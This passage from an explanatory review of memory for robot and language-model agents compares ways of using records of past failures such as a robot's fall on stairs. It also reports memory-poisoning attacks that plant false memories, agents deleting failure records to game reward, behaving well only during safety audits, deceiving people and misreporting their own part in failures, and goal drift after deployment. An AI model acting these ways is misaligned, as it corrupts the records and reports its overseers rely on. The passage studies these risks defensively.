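Once the program finds the record of the fall, it can add the record to the policy's input, use it to lower the estimated value of going forward, or block that action outright. It could also have trained on the fall earlier. The table compares these uses.

| Use of the memory | Does it work if the policy has forgotten? | How it can fail | Cost when the robot acts |
|---|---|---|---|
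| Input | Only if the policy uses the record well | The policy ignores or misreads it | A longer input |
| Value estimate | Yes, unless the network's own estimate outweighs it | Safe trips nearby outweigh the fall | A search |
| Veto | Yes | It blocks safe actions or misses new dangers | A check on every action |
| Training example | Only if training repeats it often enough | The lesson fades again | None |

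No experiment seems to compare all four on the same catastrophe. The separate results favour a veto for dangers that people can recognise in advance. The Blocker was reliable in Pong. Replaying catastrophes did not help DQN, and the danger buffer helped only in some games.

However, a veto must very rarely block safe actions. Suppose a delivery takes 500 actions and the check wrongly blocks 1% of safe ones. Only 0.7% of deliveries would finish without a false block. Raising that to 95% would require the check to wrongly block no more than about one safe action in 10,000. A note in the input can be less accurate, because the policy can weigh it against what the robot sees.

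Memory used as an input is also easier to abuse than memory used as a veto. DeChant points out that examples in a language model's context can override its safety training, and suggests that retrieved memories could do the same, by accident or through an attack. Ding and colleagues describe how an attacker could use one ordinary conversation to plant a false memory that takes effect much later. A false note used as an input could send the robot down the stairs, whereas a false entry in a veto system could only stop it from acting. Stopping is usually safe for a robot in an office, but it may not be for a car on a motorway.

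The memory could also include accidents this robot never had. DeChant suggests that users could add records of undesirable actions, so that an agent can recognise when it is starting to do something similar. Suppose a robot makes ten deliveries a day and falls once in 10,000 deliveries. It would fall about once every 1,000 days, but a fleet of 1,000 such robots would record about one fall a day. Sharing those records would spread useful warnings, and any errors in them, to the whole fleet.

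### Failures by weaker versions

Suppose the robot's early falls happened when it rarely braked, and the current version almost always brakes. If the memory gives those falls their full weight, the robot may never use the stairs again. If it gives them no weight, the robot may fall again. Too much caution is harder to correct, because a robot that wrongly avoids the stairs never finds out that they are safe, while one that wrongly uses them will eventually fall and learn that they are dangerous.

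Whether the robot should try the stairs again depends on the penalty for a fall. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the stairs are now safe, and the robot has 1,000 deliveries left. Safe stairs would save 7 per delivery, or 7,000 in total, so the expected gain is 0.1 × 7,000, or 700. If the stairs are still dangerous, the robot falls once and returns to the kitchen route for good. If the penalty is −100, the expected loss is at most 0.9 × 95, or about 86, so the trial is worthwhile. If it is −5,000, the expected loss could be as high as 4,500, so the robot should stay away until it has better evidence.

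A record of what the robot was doing at the time could provide some of that evidence. Suppose the log covers 40 early trips past the stairs. The robot braked on ten of them and fell once. It fell on nine of the other 30. Over all 40 trips, it fell 25% of the time, for an expected return of −28.75. On the trips with braking, it fell 10% of the time, for an expected return of −14.5, which is closer to the kitchen route's −12 but still worse. With only ten such trips, though, the true rate of falls with braking could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to above 40%. The designer can see from the separate count that the next thing to test is braking beside the stairs.

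Giving old failures less weight as they age is simpler but riskier. Uesato and colleagues found that later versions of their humanoid agents weren't always safer, so age is a poor guide to whether a failure still applies. A designer could instead retest the current version in a simulator under the recorded conditions. Passing would justify somewhat less caution, but not deleting the record, because the robot could still fall under slightly different conditions.

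Tests of REM offer indirect evidence that notes that help a weaker agent may hurt a stronger one. Chen and colleagues tested it with five language models. The three weakest, which fixed at most 31% of the bugs without memory, gained between 1 and 4 percentage points from the four-part page. The two strongest, which fixed more than 47% without memory, lost between 2 and 9 points under every form of memory tested, even when the program supplied the page from the correct past run. Each result comes from a single round of 99 bugs, so some of the differences could be luck. The notes came from successful runs, so excessive caution about old failures didn't cause the loss. Chen and colleagues recommend briefly testing each new model without memory before deciding whether to add it.

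### What to forget

Yalnizyan-Carson and Richards found that deleting some memories can help. They limited the memory to a share of the grid's positions, and once it was full, each new entry replaced the one that had gone longest without an update. With keys that reflected the layout, agents in most of the mazes did best when the memory had room for 60% to 70% of the positions. They took shorter paths to the reward because neighbouring positions more often led to the same choice of direction. With keys that ignored the layout, any limit made agents perform worse.

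The improvement from forgetting was modest, and some of it may have come from the way the memory stored results. Each entry held only the latest return for each action, so one roundabout trip could make a good action look bad. A memory that averaged several returns might benefit less from forgetting.

The benefit also depended on which entries the program deleted, and it disappeared when the program deleted them at random. Deleting the oldest entries worked because it kept those for doorways and positions near the reward, which the agent updated often, and removed those for positions at the edges, which it rarely visited. As in NEC, such a rule could delete the record of a fall once the robot avoids the stairs, but the study couldn't show this because its mazes contained no dangers.

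Outdated records can mislead the agent, so the program needs to replace old information with new. Saving space is a weaker reason to forget. There is little need to delete records of catastrophes for that purpose, because a thousand pages of REM's usual length would take up about a megabyte.

Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this ability in a series of corridors. At the start of each corridor, the agent sees a new signal showing which way to turn at the end, and any earlier signal no longer applies. With one corridor, the agent only has to retain the signal, but with more it also has to replace the old signal with the new one. The table gives success rates in percent for corridors of random length, averaged over ten training runs.

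| Type of memory | 1 corridor | 3 corridors | 10 corridors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a recurrent network that learns when to forget | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Fast and Forgetful Memory, in which old information fades | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Stable Hadamard Memory, which learns what to strengthen or weaken | 91 | 6 | 0 |
| GTrXL, a transformer that stores past states | 57 | 16 | 1 |
| No memory | 24 | 0 | 0 |

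Two types of memory that retained a single signal well almost always failed when they had to replace it. The transformer did about as well as random guessing at three junctions, which succeeds 12.5% of the time. Fast and Forgetful Memory succeeded in most tests when all the corridors had the same length, so its difficulty seems to be replacing information at unpredictable times.

The LSTM's advantage did not extend to a second task, in which the agent has to find coloured cubes on a grid. In the version with one cube, where nothing needs replacing, the LSTM succeeded only 52% of the time, while the other three types of memory always succeeded. Every agent scored zero on the harder versions, in which cubes move around and information that was irrelevant can become useful again.

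Those harder versions resemble a staircase that is wet on some mornings and dry on others. If the robot replaces "the floor is slippery" with "the floor is dry", it loses a warning it will need again, so it has to keep both and know which applies today. The memories in these tests last only one episode, so the results don't carry over directly to a permanent store of past failures. But a permanent store can have the same problem. Ding and colleagues point out that an old summary can override fresh evidence if it matches the search better.

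A program can also remove a record from the agent's context but keep it in the store. REM does this with the detailed record of an old fix. When the record stayed in the context, the agent fixed fewer bugs in all three rounds, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The agent used about half of the names it received in either case, so any harm probably came from how long the record influenced its later decisions. A hint about a bug needs to stay in the context for only one turn, but a warning about the stairs has to stay until the robot has passed them.

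### Who can read, correct and delete the record

A detailed record of an agent's past could do harm as well as prevent it. DeChant describes four risks:

- Deception. To keep up a false account over several weeks, an agent has to remember both what it did and what it told people about it.
- Unwanted retention. The office robot might remember who visited whose desk, and an employer, the manufacturer or a government could search that record.
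- Unpredictability. The contents of the memory depend on events after deployment, and the agent may combine them in ways nobody expected.
- Situational awareness. An agent that remembers past safety audits might learn when they happen, and behave well only then.

There is little evidence that memory helps agents deceive people. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to act illegally in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. But a scratchpad also lets a model reason at greater length, so the extra deception may have come from better planning rather than remembering past events.

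To limit these risks, DeChant proposes four principles:

1. People should be able to interpret the memories.
2. Users should be able to add and delete them.
3. The memories should be separable from the rest of the system.
4. The agent should not be able to edit them once they exist.

The fourth principle prevents the robot from cheating by deleting records of its falls. If its reward depends on how many falls its memory contains, deleting a record is easier than avoiding a fall. But the principle doesn't ensure that records are accurate when they are written. A language-model agent that writes its own account of a failure can get the cause wrong or leave out its own part in it. People could check that account against a log of sensor readings and actions kept by a separate program.

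The second and fourth principles are in some tension, as DeChant acknowledges, because a format that is easy for users to change may also be easy for the agent to change. Later corrections, like the one for the parcel on the wrong desk, need the same protection from the agent as the original entries. One solution is to keep the original entry and add corrections to it, each with the name of the person who made it. However, privacy sometimes requires deleting the entry.

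The effect of deleting a memory depends on how the agent uses it. Suppose an employee who appears in the video of a fall asks the company to delete it. If the robot uses the video only as input, deleting it ends its influence. If the program has also trained the policy on it, some influence may remain in the parameters, and DeChant notes that methods for removing information from trained networks are not yet reliable. Ding and colleagues add that deletion should also cover every record derived from the original, such as summaries. The company could delete the video but keep the sentence about wet floors, which doesn't identify anyone.

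Memory can also make an agent easier to supervise. People can't watch everything a robot does, but they could search its memory and ask what differed between two deliveries. Explaining why the robot acted as it did also starts with an accurate history. DeChant adds that an agent's own past is easier to withhold from it than most information. If developers leave public facts out of its training, an agent with internet access can still find them online, unlike the details of last Monday's delivery.

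These benefits depend on people being able to read the memory, and so does much of the protection against a less obvious risk. A 2026 essay, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, argues that learning after deployment could change an agent's goals. It describes three ways this might happen:

- Developers choose the training tasks before release, but not the situations an agent meets at work. A robot that earns rewards only for punctuality might collect notes about shortcuts and about the hours when nobody checks the cameras. Each note could be accurate, while together they make the robot less careful.
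- An agent that reflects on conflicts between its goals might replace them with a simpler principle, and save that conclusion for later.
- Agents that share a memory could pass changed goals on to one another.

The second route is the most disputed. The essay acknowledges that several other researchers object that an agent can think about how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. It argues that planning already involves questioning smaller goals, and that conflicting instructions or unfamiliar situations could lead an agent to question larger ones. Before agents had lasting memory, any conclusion they reached this way was lost when the conversation ended.

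An agent's values might also change in effect without any change in its stated goals. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) gives the example of an agent meant to be helpful and harmless to people. If it stored the conclusion that some AI systems count as people, it would apply the same values very differently. The piece proposes testing such changes in simple text-based worlds with existing memory systems, but reports no experiments of its own.

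According to the 2026 essay, these risks are much smaller if the memories are readable text and the agent can't drift arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested. A drawback of text is that an agent could copy its files more easily than its network. Safety tests before release will also reveal less about an agent that later collects months of memories. If the memory can be separated from the agent, as DeChant recommends, testers can run the agent with and without it to see whether the memory has changed the agent's behaviour, and remove the memory if it has.
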